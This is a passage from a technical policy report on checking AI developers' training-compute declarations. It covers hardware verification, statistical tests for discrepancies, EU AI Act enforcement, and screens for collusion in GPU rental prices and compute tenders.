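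Cankaya and colleagues estimate that developing a demonstration gateway would cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts. Running the full system would cost more, because the developer has to store the traffic for as long as the agreement requires and both sides have to guard the site. Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept the system only if its total cost stays below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. For a $1 billion cluster, those limits are $100 million and $10 million. These are targets, and nobody has yet measured the real cost.

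The gateway is also better suited to models serving users than to training, because a training run exchanges little data with the outside world. Most of the relevant traffic passes between chips inside the data centre, and those links are much harder to tap because they carry far more data. Cankaya suggests recording random samples of this traffic, and engineers are still testing whether this would work.

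Cankaya argues that researchers should largely give up trying to build complex chips that rival states can both trust, but Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their enclosure is feasible. A regulator checking a company that buys Nvidia chips can probably leave this dispute aside, because the company is unlikely to have altered the silicon. The dispute matters more for developers that design their own chips.

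### What is ready in 2026

In April 2026, Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on self-reported compute and had no independent technical way to check it.

| Method | Who records | Who checks | What it shows about total FLOP | Main costs | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial re-running | Developer, and chip firmware in Shavit's scheme | Inspector, on a cluster both sides trust | Size of the declared run | Storing checkpoints; repeating part of the work | Experimental; no provably secure method |
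| Signed operation counts | Counters in each chip | Regulator, using the chip designer's public key | Operations on each chip, including excluded work | New or modified chips | Basic counters exist; secure ones need research and development |
| Confidential-computing attestation | Chip | Regulator, using the chip designer's public key | Nothing directly; identifies the software | Suitable chips and approved software | Commercial, but for security |
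| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Processor enclosed with the AI chip | Regulator or another state | Whether a model used less than a set amount | Enclosures and a monitored supply chain | Design |
| Network taps | Gateway on the data centre's cables | Inspector, through random challenges | Little about training without internal taps | Storing traffic; guarding the site | Design, using existing types of component |
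| Power sensors | Device on the power supply | Inspector | Type of work, and a weak limit on operations | Sensors and analysis | Tested on small numbers of GPUs |

A regulator could already ask developers to keep checkpoints and commit to them with hashes during training. This requires no new hardware, and the regulator could re-run stretches of the training run later, once it had a trusted cluster and a better test.

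### Proving that no other run took place

Even a perfect record of one cluster does not show a run on another. An inspector therefore has to cover every cluster large enough for a second run to rule one out. For the EU threshold, this includes any cluster of a few thousand H100s, and smaller ones if the developer has more time or can combine several sites.

Within a known cluster, the inspector can use a compute balance and power sensors to look for undeclared work. Cankaya describes another check, in which the inspector fills a machine's memory with random data and then requests parts of it at short notice. If the machine returns them fast enough, its memory has no room left for a hidden model. Filling the fast memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives would take several hours. The chips could do no other work during that time. Engineers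 have begun experimenting with the method.

Finding every cluster is harder. Shavit proposes an international register that follows each chip from the factory to its owner. But by 2023 manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Many of these lack the necessary security features, and governments may not be able to locate them. Several owners could also each contribute a few chips to a shared run. Inspectors would then have to treat them as one large owner, which would require many more inspections.

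Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight proposals for international agreements and sorted their measures into three tasks: controlling monitored facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. The proposals focus most on controlling monitored facilities. As the compute needed for a violation falls, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because smaller sites would then be enough.

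A regulator can establish how much a developer trained a known model without finding every cluster. Shavit would require each run to start from random weights generated from a short, recorded seed. If a verified transcript leads from those weights to the model on sale, the developer can't have trained them elsewhere in between. The requirement also prevents the developer from declaring one long run as several shorter ones. But the transcript doesn't show how the developer obtained its data. If another cluster generated synthetic data for the run, the transcript would contain only the generated text, though the Commission might also count the compute used to generate it.

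## Deciding whether a discrepancy shows a false declaration

Outside estimates almost never match a compute declaration exactly, because both the estimates and honest declarations contain errors. To decide whether a gap points to a false declaration, an investigator needs to know how often honest errors would produce a gap that large, how often a false declaration would, and how common false declarations are.

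### Measuring the gap in logarithms

A hardware-based estimate of training compute is the product of chips, time, peak speed and utilisation, so errors in these inputs multiply. An input that is 20% too high makes the whole estimate 20% too high. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the errors add. It also treats overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally. If the true total is 10^25 FLOP, an estimate three times too high is off by 2 × 10^25 FLOP and one three times too low is off by 0.67 × 10^25 FLOP, but both are the same distance from the true total on a logarithmic scale. A sum of several independent errors also tends towards a normal distribution, which the calculations below assume.

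A standard deviation of 0.2 in log10 is a factor of about 1.6. Roughly two-thirds of such estimates fall within that factor of the true total, and 90% within a factor of 2.1. This is optimistic for an outsider, since the best confidence label that Epoch AI gives has a 90% range of a factor of 3 either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.29. Utilisation contributes little of this, because a 90% range of 30% to 50% corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 0.07. Most of the uncertainty usually comes from not knowing which chips did the training and for how long, so an investigator will often need suppliers' records to get down to 0.2.

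### Combining two estimates

Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Two outside estimates put the total at 1.6 × 10^25 and 2.0 × 10^25, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 in log10. The investigator averages the logarithms of the estimates and subtracts that of the declaration:

(25.20 + 25.30) ÷ 2 − 24.90 = 0.35

The average corresponds to 1.79 × 10^25 FLOP, about 2.2 times the declared figure. Its standard error depends on ρ, the correlation between the errors of the two estimates:

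standard error = 0.2 × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), the standard error is 0.141 and the average is 2.5 standard errors above the declaration. If ρ is 0.8, the standard error rises to 0.190 and the average is 1.8 standard errors above the declaration. An honest developer would show a gap at least this large in about one in 150 cases if the errors are independent, and about one in 30 if ρ is 0.8.

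Errors are correlated when the estimates share an assumption. An estimate from electricity use and another from cooling equipment will both be wrong if the investigator has the wrong dates for the run. Adding more estimates of the same kind helps very little. At a correlation of 0.8, the standard error can't fall below 0.179 however many estimates there are, so the same average gap would never reach two standard errors. A cloud provider's bill is more useful because its errors have different causes. To estimate the correlation ρ, the investigator can apply both methods to models with known training compute and check whether their errors are in the same direction.

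Averaging the estimates also does not remove a bias they share. If both estimates include electricity used to serve customers, the investigator has to subtract that use before comparing them with the declaration.

The Commission's 30% margin also means that a developer that honestly declares 8 × 10^24 could have a true total of up to 1.04 × 10^25. The average is only 1.7 standard errors from that total if the errors are independent, or 1.2 if they are correlated.

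### False alarms and missed violations

An investigator raises a false alarm by treating an honest declaration as false, and misses a violation by accepting a false one. A higher cut-off for suspicion reduces false alarms but increases missed violations.

To limit false alarms to 5%, the investigator would set the cut-off 1.645 standard errors above the declaration. For a declaration of 8 × 10^24, this means an average estimate of 1.37 × 10^25 with independent errors, or 1.64 × 10^25 at a correlation of 0.8. The average in the example is above both cut-offs, but many false declarations would escape:

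| True total | Missed, independent errors | Missed, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 66% | 76% |
| 1.6 × 10^25 | 31% | 52% |
| 3.2 × 10^25 | Under 1% | 6% |

The right cut-off depends on what the investigator will do next. A 5% false-alarm rate is acceptable if an alarm leads to a letter asking for an explanation, but far too high if it leads directly to a fine.

### How base rates change the conclusion

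The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the declaration is false, divided by its probability if the declaration is true. The simplest version compares a true total equal to the declaration with one equal to the average estimate. With normally distributed errors and the average z standard errors from the declaration, this gives:

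likelihood ratio = e^(z² ÷ 2)

Before rounding, z is 2.47 for independent errors and 1.84 for correlated ones, so the ratios are about 21 and 5.5.

The investigator then needs a base rate, the share of comparable declarations that are false. If it is 2%, the odds before looking at the evidence are 2 to 98. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds:

(2 ÷ 98) × 21 ≈ 0.43, or a probability of 0.43 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 30%

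These ratios overstate the evidence because they assume that, if the declaration is false, the actual total is the one that best fits the estimates. A more cautious investigator might assume that a false declaration could hide any total between 10^25 and 10^26, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The table gives the results of both approaches.

| True total if the declaration is false | Correlation | Likelihood ratio | Probability of falsity, 2% base rate | Probability of falsity, 20% base rate |
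|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the average estimate | 0 | 21 | 30% | 84% |
| Equal to the average estimate | 0.8 | 5.5 | 10% | 58% |
| Between 10^25 and 10^26 | 0 | 7.2 | 13% | 64% |
| Between 10^25 and 10^26 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 5% | 37% |

The same two estimates can therefore justify anything from mild curiosity to strong suspicion. If 2% of declarations are false, honest ones outnumber them by 49 to 1, so even rare honest errors can account for most of the large gaps an investigator sees. Reading "once in 150 honest cases" as a 1-in-150 chance that this developer is honest would be a serious mistake.

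Nobody yet knows the base rate of false declarations. A figure near 20% might be reasonable for developers that have large clusters and declare totals just below the threshold, and 2% for developers in general, but both are guesses. Random audits would help, though slowly. If a regulator audited 30 declarations thoroughly and found none false, the base rate could still be nearly 10% at the usual 95% confidence level.

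### Figures bunched below the threshold

A regulator can also examine many declarations together. If some developers understate their totals to avoid the EU's duties, declared figures will cluster just below 10^25 and be scarce just above it. The standard check is a density test of the kind devised by the economist Justin McCrary. The analyst sorts the figures into narrow bins, fits a smooth curve to the counts on each side of the threshold, and tests whether the two curves meet there. A sudden drop at the threshold suggests that developers are controlling which side their figures fall on.

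The test needs far more data than AI regulators have. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* reports an estimate of about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and only models near the threshold help much in detecting bunching. Suppose ten declarations lie within a factor of 1.5 of the threshold. If models are about equally common on either side, roughly five should be below it without manipulation. To keep the false alarm rate under 5%, the analyst could infer manipulation only if at least nine were below. If developers had moved two of the five models above the threshold to below it, so that each of the ten had a 70% chance of appearing below, the test would detect the manipulation only about 15% of the time. With 40 declarations in the same range, it would detect it about 80% of the time.

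*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, though many will probably be far above it. Epoch AI projects around 30 notable models above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. However, California and New York don't require developers to state a training compute figure, so there may be no declarations to test. Even in the EU, the regulator would have to request figures for models below the threshold.

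Bunching can also be honest. Erben and colleagues note that developers have a rough idea of the available compute 3 to 12 months before training and have usually committed the resources by the time it starts. A developer that wants to avoid the extra duties can plan a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and declare it accurately. This may weaken the law, but it isn't false reporting. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns that developers could stay below the threshold in this way by using techniques that improve a model while saving training compute.

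Outside estimates can help separate honest planning from false declarations. The estimates should scatter around the declared figures if developers planned honestly, and be higher on average if they lied. For nine models bunched near the threshold, with independent errors of 0.2 in log10 units, the standard error of the average gap is 0.067. An average gap of 0.15, or a factor of 1.4, would then be noticeable even if no single model looked suspicious. The investigator should compare this gap with the average gap for models far from the threshold, because a method that overestimates everyone's compute would produce a gap in both groups.

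Digit tests are even less useful for declared totals. In many collections of numbers that span several orders of magnitude, about 30% begin with 1 and under 5% with 9, a pattern called Benford's law. Among 30 declarations that follow this pattern, an analyst would expect one or two to begin with 9, but four or more would do so by chance about 5% of the time. Developers that plan to stay just below 10^25 would also honestly report more totals beginning with 9. Digit tests work better on thousands of job records, where invented numbers may have unnatural last digits, but real records also contain patterns because engineers often allocate chips in groups of eight and stop jobs at fixed time limits.

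### Choosing what to audit

So few models are near the threshold that a regulator can examine every declaration between, say, 5 × 10^24 and 10^25. It should also examine developers with unexplained gaps and a few chosen at random, so that no developer can be sure of escaping an audit. The random group also gives a less biased estimate of how often declarations are false than the suspicious cases would.

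Within a developer's files, random sampling replaces a complete check. Rearranging the earlier formula for random checks gives the number needed for a 90% chance of finding at least one false record when a share p is false:

n = ln(1 − 0.90) ÷ ln(1 − p)

If 1% of the records in a very large file are false, an investigator must check about 230 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one, assuming a check always exposes a false record. In a file of 1,000 records with 10 false ones, about 205 checks are enough. In a file of 100 with a single false one, the investigator has to check 90. If a check exposes a false record only half the time, the number for a very large file doubles to about 460. The checker must also report the results honestly, and some pollution auditors in India did not.

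Finding no false records in a sample doesn't prove that the whole file is accurate. If 0.3% of the records were false, checking 230 at random would have only a 50% chance of finding one. The investigator should also weight the sample by GPU-hours. A single mislabelled job that used a million GPU-hours could be listed among thousands of small tests, and choosing job records with equal probability would probably miss it.

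### When false reporting doesn't pay

Shavit assumes that a developer is a "covert adversary", one that will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant. For a company weighing costs against benefits, the condition for deterrence is:

audit probability × detection probability × penalty > gain from misreporting

The European Commission's text of *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €300 million. If the regulator audits 30% of declarations and each audit has a 50% chance of detecting a false one, the expected penalty is €45 million. That would deter the developer if avoiding the extra duties saved it €20 million.

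A developer with a turnover of €200 million faces a maximum penalty of only €15 million. At the same audit and detection rates, its expected penalty is €2.25 million. Even if detection were certain, the penalty would be smaller than a gain of €20 million.

Actual fines may be much smaller than the maximum, because the European Commission must consider proportionality and the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. If the large developer expected a fine of €30 million, the expected penalty would fall to €4.5 million and the fine alone would no longer deter it. The Commission must also find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. A discrepancy alone doesn't establish either, so the investigator needs to find out how the error arose.

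Detection becomes more likely over time. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the European Commission five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and a formal request for information restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years. For a continuing breach, the period starts only when the breach ends. If the developer had an independent 15% chance of being caught each year, the chance over five years would be 56%. That figure is probably too high when each audit relies on the same records, but a whistleblower or a new supplier record could still expose a false declaration years later.

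The most serious consequence may be losing access to the EU market, which could cost a developer far more than a fine of 3% of its turnover. *Article 93* allows the European Commission to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where necessary and appropriate.

### A graded response

The European Commission (2025) promises a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" in its guidelines. This approach suits compute discrepancies because the early steps place little burden on an honest developer and produce evidence that can justify the later ones.

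The AI Office can ask the developer for an explanation in a structured dialogue before it sends a formal request. In the worked case, even a 5% or 10% chance of a false declaration justifies asking. If the developer shows that a third of the computing behind both estimates was serving users, the average estimate falls to 1.19 × 10^25. That is 1.2 standard errors above the declaration if the errors are independent and 0.9 if they are correlated. The investigator then no longer has a strong reason for suspicion, but the estimate is still above the threshold, so it would be sensible to confirm the explanation with job records.

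If the explanation is missing or unsupported, the Office can formally request information under Article 91. According to the European Commission's text, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office should ask for records whose errors are independent of those in the existing estimates. Suppose the developer's cloud invoices are ten times as likely under a false declaration as under an honest one. If the original estimates have a correlation of 0.8 and 2% of declarations are false, the invoices raise the probability that this declaration is false from 10% to 53%. If 20% of declarations are false, they raise it from 58% to 93%.

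If the records are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the board of member-state representatives. The European Commission's implementing regulation allows the Office to request the model's weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. This access can match that of the developer's employees. When choosing outside experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they had with providers in at least the previous 12 months. The regulation doesn't mention the cluster that trained the model, which may not be the one that hosts it, so the Office should request training logs separately.

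The Commission can open proceedings that may lead to a fine. It must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential information removed. The Commission therefore needs to be able to explain its estimates, their shared assumptions and its choice of base rate to experts hired to challenge them. It can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of misleading information. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

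The European Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk without proving that the developer's declaration was false. Under Article 52, the developer would then have to wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. When the compute evidence is ambiguous but the model is clearly powerful, designation may be easier to defend than a fine.

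## Screening prices and bids for signs of collusion

A cloud provider's bills are useful evidence about a developer only if the provider acts independently, and its prices can show signs that it doesn't. A screen is a statistical test that flags markets or bids for investigation but doesn't prove collusion. Screens work best on the prices customers actually paid, which are hard to get in the market for AI compute.

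### Why list prices mislead

Cloud providers post list prices for on-demand rental, which customers can start and stop when they like. Spot rentals are usually cheaper because the provider can interrupt them. However, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that most GPU rental takes place under contracts of six months or longer, at prices that rarely appear in any public database. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, gives its preliminary understanding that the market is fragmented and that buyers and sellers set most prices in opaque two-party deals.

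List prices can be well above what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed H100 rentals from smaller GPU clouds was $2.74 per GPU-hour on 16 October. The median advertised price that week was $3.53 across 36 listings from 34 providers, or 29% higher. The samples and dates differ, so the gap is only a rough guide to the usual discount.

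According to SemiAnalysis, providers usually keep the on-demand list price fixed and let the share of chips in use rise and fall. They change the price only when too many chips are idle or none are left, so list prices stay flat for a long time and then jump. A screen for unusually stable prices would flag almost every provider that behaved this way. It could also miss collusion, since two clouds with different list prices might have agreed on the discounts they offer large customers.

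### The published indexes

Several companies now publish an average price per GPU-hour. Their methods differ enough to change the result of a screen.

| Index | Prices used | Treatment of unusual prices | H100 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data | Rental platforms, smaller clouds and a sister company's exchange | Adjusts for differences in configuration | $2.64, late May 2026 |
| Ornn | Completed transactions only, according to the companies | – | $2.63, late May 2026 |
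| SemiAnalysis composite | Large and small clouds, marketplaces and a contract survey | Rejects implausible jumps and fills gaps with the last price | $2.80, March 2026 |
| SemiAnalysis one-year contract | Survey of more than 100 market participants | Gives the middle half of prices | $2.10 to $2.70, April 2026 |
| CF Benchmarks (draft) | Posted on-demand prices, excluding the largest clouds | Drops providers whose prices move sharply | – |

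Silicon Data (2025) launched its H100 index in May 2025 with 3.5 million price points. Intercontinental Exchange plans to launch futures based on Ornn's index (Chowdhry, 2026). The two indexes were at almost the same price in late May 2026, but *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unofficial guide to Silicon Data's indexes, describes a steady, modest rise in one and a spike to about $3.20 followed by a crash in the other. An investigator looking for unusually calm prices could reach opposite conclusions about the same chip depending on which index they used.

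A rule meant to filter errors out of a price index can also remove evidence that a cartel is breaking up. Under the draft method in CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), the calculation drops any provider whose average price changes by more than 33% from its last accepted value. If a provider abandoned a price agreement and cut its price from $3.00 to $1.80, the index would drop it until its price was within 30% of the median of the others (at least $2.10 if they stayed at $3.00).

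In late 2026, S&P Global Energy launched 16 daily price assessments under its Platts brand, covering four Nvidia chips, on-demand and interruptible rental, and prices per GPU-hour and per million tokens. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives prices of $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300, two newer Nvidia chips, on 28 November. These are "implied" prices, so an investigator should find out how they were derived before comparing them with completed rentals. Ornn's data show the market's direction more clearly, with rental prices up 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100 between January and October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

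The indexes may also become targets for manipulation, like the LIBOR interest-rate benchmark, which banks manipulated through the figures they submitted. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes futures that CME Group, a large exchange operator, plans to settle against Silicon Data's indexes. Each contract would cover 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for an average month. Campbell, in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, reports that CME would miss its hoped-for early October launch because it lacked approval. The CFTC has asked how to stop a cloud provider from moving an index by changing a posted price, shifting capacity between trading venues, or withholding trades while the index is being calculated.

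Ownership also matters when assessing a price index. Don Wilson told GARP (2026), the risk managers' association, that Silicon Data's indexes are robust and hard to manipulate. Wilson founded the trading firm DRW, which has invested in Silicon Data, and co-founded the sister exchange that supplies some of Silicon Data's prices.

An investigator who needs a long public price history could start with the marketplace Vast.ai. *Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations* (2026) examined 756,152 rows of Vast.ai data covering October 2022 to November 2026. However, the data cover only one marketplace, and the study found no source for the true prices of unrecorded offers. A competition authority would need contracts from the most important firms to screen them, including the signing date, length, volume, chip type, prepayment and discount for each contract.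 Futures trading could make these records easier to get, since the CFTC has asked whether exchanges should have to arrange information-sharing with the clouds whose prices enter an index.

### Unusually stable prices

The simplest screen measures how much prices vary relative to their average, using the coefficient of variation:

CV = standard deviation ÷ mean

Colluding firms have several reasons to keep prices steady. Every change means another negotiation, and a price cut made in response to lower costs can look like cheating. Susan Athey, Kyle Bagwell and Chris Sanchirico formalised a related argument in *Collusion and Price Rigidity* (2004). In their model, each firm's costs change from month to month, and only that firm knows them. The group would earn most if the firm with the lowest costs made the sales, but then every firm would want to claim low costs. Preventing false claims can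 cost the group more than it gains, so sufficiently patient firms do better by fixing one price and ignoring cost changes.

Rosa Abrantes-Metz, Luke Froeb, John Geweke and Christopher Taylor tested the idea in *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (2006). They studied the prices that the US military paid for frozen perch before and after a bid-rigging cartel collapsed. The average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation rose by more than 200%, so the coefficient of variation more than tripled. They then looked for groups of petrol stations with unusually stable prices around Louisville, Kentucky, between 1996 and 2002, and found none.

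Cartels do not always make prices more stable. In *The Impact of Collusion on Price Behavior* (2008), Yuliya Bolotova, John Connor and Douglas Miller studied two cartels of the 1990s, in lysine (an animal-feed additive) and citric acid, both of which raised prices. Lysine prices varied less during the cartel than in more competitive periods, but citric acid prices varied more, so a screen that looked only for stable prices would have missed the citric acid cartel.

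### An invented example

Suppose a cloud provider's monthly H100 prices are $2.40, $2.10, $2.35, $1.95, $2.20 and $2.00. The mean is $2.17 and the standard deviation is $0.183, so the coefficient of variation is 8.5%. Over the next six months, the prices are $2.60, $2.62, $2.61, $2.60, $2.63 and $2.62. The mean rises to $2.61 and the standard deviation falls to $0.012, so the coefficient of variation falls to 0.5%.

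The average price has risen by 21% while the variation has almost disappeared, as one would expect if a cartel had formed. Chance is an unlikely explanation. The variance in the first period is about 230 times that in the second, and a standard test at the 5% level requires a ratio of only about 5 for two sets of six independent prices. Monthly prices aren't fully independent, but a difference this large would probably still be significant under a stricter test. But the test can't identify what caused the change, and there are at least three innocent explanations.

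The second set of prices might be an average over all the provider's contracts, including those signed many months earlier. If contracts last two years and an equal amount comes up for renewal each month, only one twenty-fourth of the average is replaced each month. Even if newly signed prices still had a coefficient of variation of 8.5%, the average would typically have one of about 0.5% over six months. Switching from new contracts to all contracts could therefore explain the entire fall in variation, and also the higher price if the older contracts were more expensive.

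**A shortage** can also keep prices steady, because a provider whose chips are all rented out may leave its posted price alone and turn customers away. The market came close to this in early 2026, and on-demand H100s had sold out by February. The monthly values of the H100 index described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 from October 2025 to March 2026, a coefficient of variation of 0.6%. Over the same period, the middle of the range for one-year contracts rose 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35. The index was almost as stable as the suspicious prices in the example, even during one of the market's sharpest recorded shortages. Its method may have contributed, since it limits sudden moves and phases in new survey results.

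**A common input cost.** Cloud providers buy similar servers, usually with Nvidia chips, and may pay similar prices for them. If those costs are stable, competition can hold rental prices steady just above them. If Nvidia raises its prices, the providers may all raise theirs at about the same time.

| Explanation | What the investigator would expect to find | Data to request |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Similar offers after discounts, with chips left unsold | Winning and losing offers, unsold capacity |
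| Long contracts | Newly signed prices that vary much more than the average | Signing date, length and price of each contract |
| Shortage | Hardly any unsold chips, waiting lists, rising renewal prices | Daily unsold capacity, refused orders, renewals |
| Common input cost | Price changes that follow costs, including at firms not under suspicion | Server and electricity invoices, outside firms' prices |

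Unsold capacity is probably the most useful of these, because a provider in a real shortage has little left to withhold. The investigator should count chips that nobody has rented, excluding those that customers have reserved but aren't using. SemiAnalysis reports that in early 2026 customers were unwilling to give up their on-demand chips, even after prices rose.

Prices can also hold steady for a few days because little business is being done. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports that all 19 of its Chinese compute indexes were unchanged for a fourth trading day in October 2026. Meanwhile, one provider had raised its quote for a five-year contract, but the customer hadn't yet signed.

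### Sudden changes in price behaviour

A structural break is a lasting change in the average price, its variation, or its relationship with costs. A break may mark the start of a cartel or its end, which is often abrupt because a member leaves or an authority intervenes. To test for a break, the analyst fits one model to the whole period, then separate models before and after a possible break date, and checks whether the separate models fit significantly better. If the date isn't known in advance, the analyst tries many dates and uses a stricter cut-off for significance.

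Many breaks in GPU prices have plausible causes other than collusion. Tunguz, an investor who writes about the industry, found that the B200 price on Ornn's index rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks in spring 2026. He links the jumps to the release of new AI models, which increased demand for chips with more memory. A break would be more suspicious if it coincided with a meeting between rivals and did not also appear at comparable firms or in comparable regions.

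Searching many price series also produces false alarms. If the 16 Platts assessments were independent, testing all of them at the 5% level would give a 56% chance of at least one false alarm. These prices are related, so the true chance would be lower, but an analyst should still decide in advance which series and dates to test.

### Prices that don't follow costs

Under strong competition, a lasting fall in every firm's costs should eventually reach customers. The analyst can test this by comparing changes in price with changes in cost:

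change in price = a + b × change in cost

Here b is the pass-through rate, the share of a cost change that appears in the price. With constant unit costs and no shortage, perfect competition gives a rate of 1. A cartel acting as a monopolist would pass on only half the change if the demand curve is a straight line. With other demand curves, a monopolist can pass on more, so a low rate is only a reason to look further.

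A rough calculation can test whether higher costs explain the $0.45 rise in the example. At about 1.4 kW per H100 and 8 cents per kWh, electricity costs about 11 cents per GPU-hour. The electricity price would have to reach about 40 cents per kWh to add $0.45. If a GPU costs $40,000 including its share of the server and network, lasts five years and is rented out 80% of the time, the hardware costs $1.14 per rented hour. Hardware prices would have to rise by about 39% to add $0.45. An increase that large could affect the cost of new machines, but not of those the provider has already paid for.

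In a shortage, even competitive prices can rise far above costs, because customers bid against one another for a fixed number of chips. The investigator therefore needs to see whether cloud providers with spare chips cut their prices once supply catches up, as competitors normally would. Colluding providers would try to hold their prices.

### Stable market shares and withheld supply

Many cartels divide up the market, so their members' shares hardly change even when demand does. A simple measure of how much shares have changed is half the sum of the absolute changes. If three cloud providers move from 40%, 35% and 25% to 48%, 30% and 22%, the result is 8 percentage points, meaning that 8% of the market has shifted between providers. If they move to 41%, 34% and 25%, the result is 1 point.

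Long contracts keep shares stable too, because few customers are free to switch in any one month. A shortage has the same effect, because when every provider is sold out, each one's share of sales is its share of the available chips, which may depend on how Nvidia allocated them. The analyst should therefore measure shares of newly signed contracts and check whether large customers ever change supplier. It is more suspicious if a cloud wins a customer from a rival and the rival soon wins a customer of similar size from that cloud.

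Another screen looks for firms that hold back supply while prices rise. At such times, a firm with spare chips would often gain by renting out more of them, unless it expected its rivals to do the same in response. Supply cuts by memory makers, further up the supply chain, could also be a sign of collusion.

Supply can also fall behind demand without any agreement. In early 2026, server makers raised their prices by more than the increase in their component costs, and SemiAnalysis reports that some cloud operators delayed or abandoned new clusters as a result. Rental supply tightened and prices rose. To distinguish this from collusion, an investigator would compare the date of each decision to delay with the server quotes the operator had received. A delay that made financial sense only if rivals delayed too would deserve closer attention.

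### Screening bids for public compute tenders

Governments and universities that buy compute through sealed bids keep every offer, including the losing ones. In a rigged tender, the bidders usually choose a winner among themselves, and the others submit deliberately high offers called cover bids. Cover bids are often close to one another and well above the winning bid, so that none of them wins by accident.

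The analyst can measure the spread with the coefficient of variation and the gap with the relative distance:

relative distance = (second-lowest bid − lowest bid) ÷ standard deviation of the losing bids

Here are two invented tenders, with the bids in dollars per GPU-hour:

| | Bids | CV | Gap between two lowest | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tender A | 2.05, 2.12, 2.25, 2.38, 2.60 | 9.6% | $0.07 | 0.3 |
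| Tender B | 2.50, 2.62, 2.64, 2.65, 2.67 | 2.6% | $0.12 | 5.8 |

Tender B has the pattern expected of cover bids. The relative distance requires at least three bids, and no measure of the losing bids will help with a tender that attracts only two.

Bidders may also take turns winning. If four equally strong firms competed independently for eight tenders, the chance of each winning exactly two would be about 4%. But rotation can also occur without collusion, which is especially likely in this market because a cloud provider that wins a large order may have no chips left for the next one. It then bids high or stays away until it has more. The analyst should check each bidder's free capacity on the date of the tender before treating the pattern as evidence of collusion.

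Martin Huber and David Imhof combined such measures in *Machine Learning with Screens for Detecting Bid-Rigging Cartels* (2019). They used several hundred Swiss construction tenders, some rigged by known cartels and others competitive. Models trained on part of the sample correctly classified more than 80% of the remaining tenders. The coefficient of variation and a measure of the gap between the two lowest bids were among the best predictors.

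Base rates matter here as much as they do for compute declarations. If 50 of 1,000 tenders were rigged and the model correctly classified 80% of each kind, it would flag 40 rigged tenders and 190 competitive ones, so about one flag in six would be correct.

The models also work less well outside the country they were trained in. Huber, Imhof and Rieko Ishii tried the method on a Japanese construction cartel in *Transnational Machine Learning with Screens for Flagging Bid-Rigging Cartels* (2022). Models trained and tested on Japanese tenders were right about 90% of the time, but accuracy fell substantially when the researchers trained them on Japanese tenders and tested them on Swiss ones, or the reverse. On some measures, competitive Japanese bids looked like rigged Swiss ones.

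Compute tenders could easily cause the same mistake. If 80% of each bidder's cost is for the same servers at the same price, and the rest has a coefficient of variation of 10% across bidders, total costs have a coefficient of variation of only 2%. Honest bids based on those costs would be even closer together than the bids in Tender B. A public buyer would therefore need a model trained on compute tenders, including some known to be rigged, and there is no obvious collection of those.

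Cartels that include only some of the bidders are harder to detect because honest bids disguise the pattern. In *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-Rigging Cartels* (2022), Hannes Wallimann, Imhof and Huber suggest calculating the screens for every possible group of three or four bids in a tender. If three of six cloud providers colluded, one of the 20 possible groups of three would contain only their bids.

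### How much weight to give a screen

Supporters of screens point out that the main alternative is to wait for a cartel member to confess. Leniency gives immunity or a reduced fine to a member that does, but firms have little reason to come forward if they don't expect to be caught. Screens can find cartels that nobody has reported. In *Screening for Bid Rigging—Does It Work?* (2018), Imhof, Yavuz Karagök and Samuel Rutz screened Swiss road-building tenders with no prior information about collusion and identified a suspicious group of firms. The Swiss competition commission opened an investigation and fined the firms involved in 2016.

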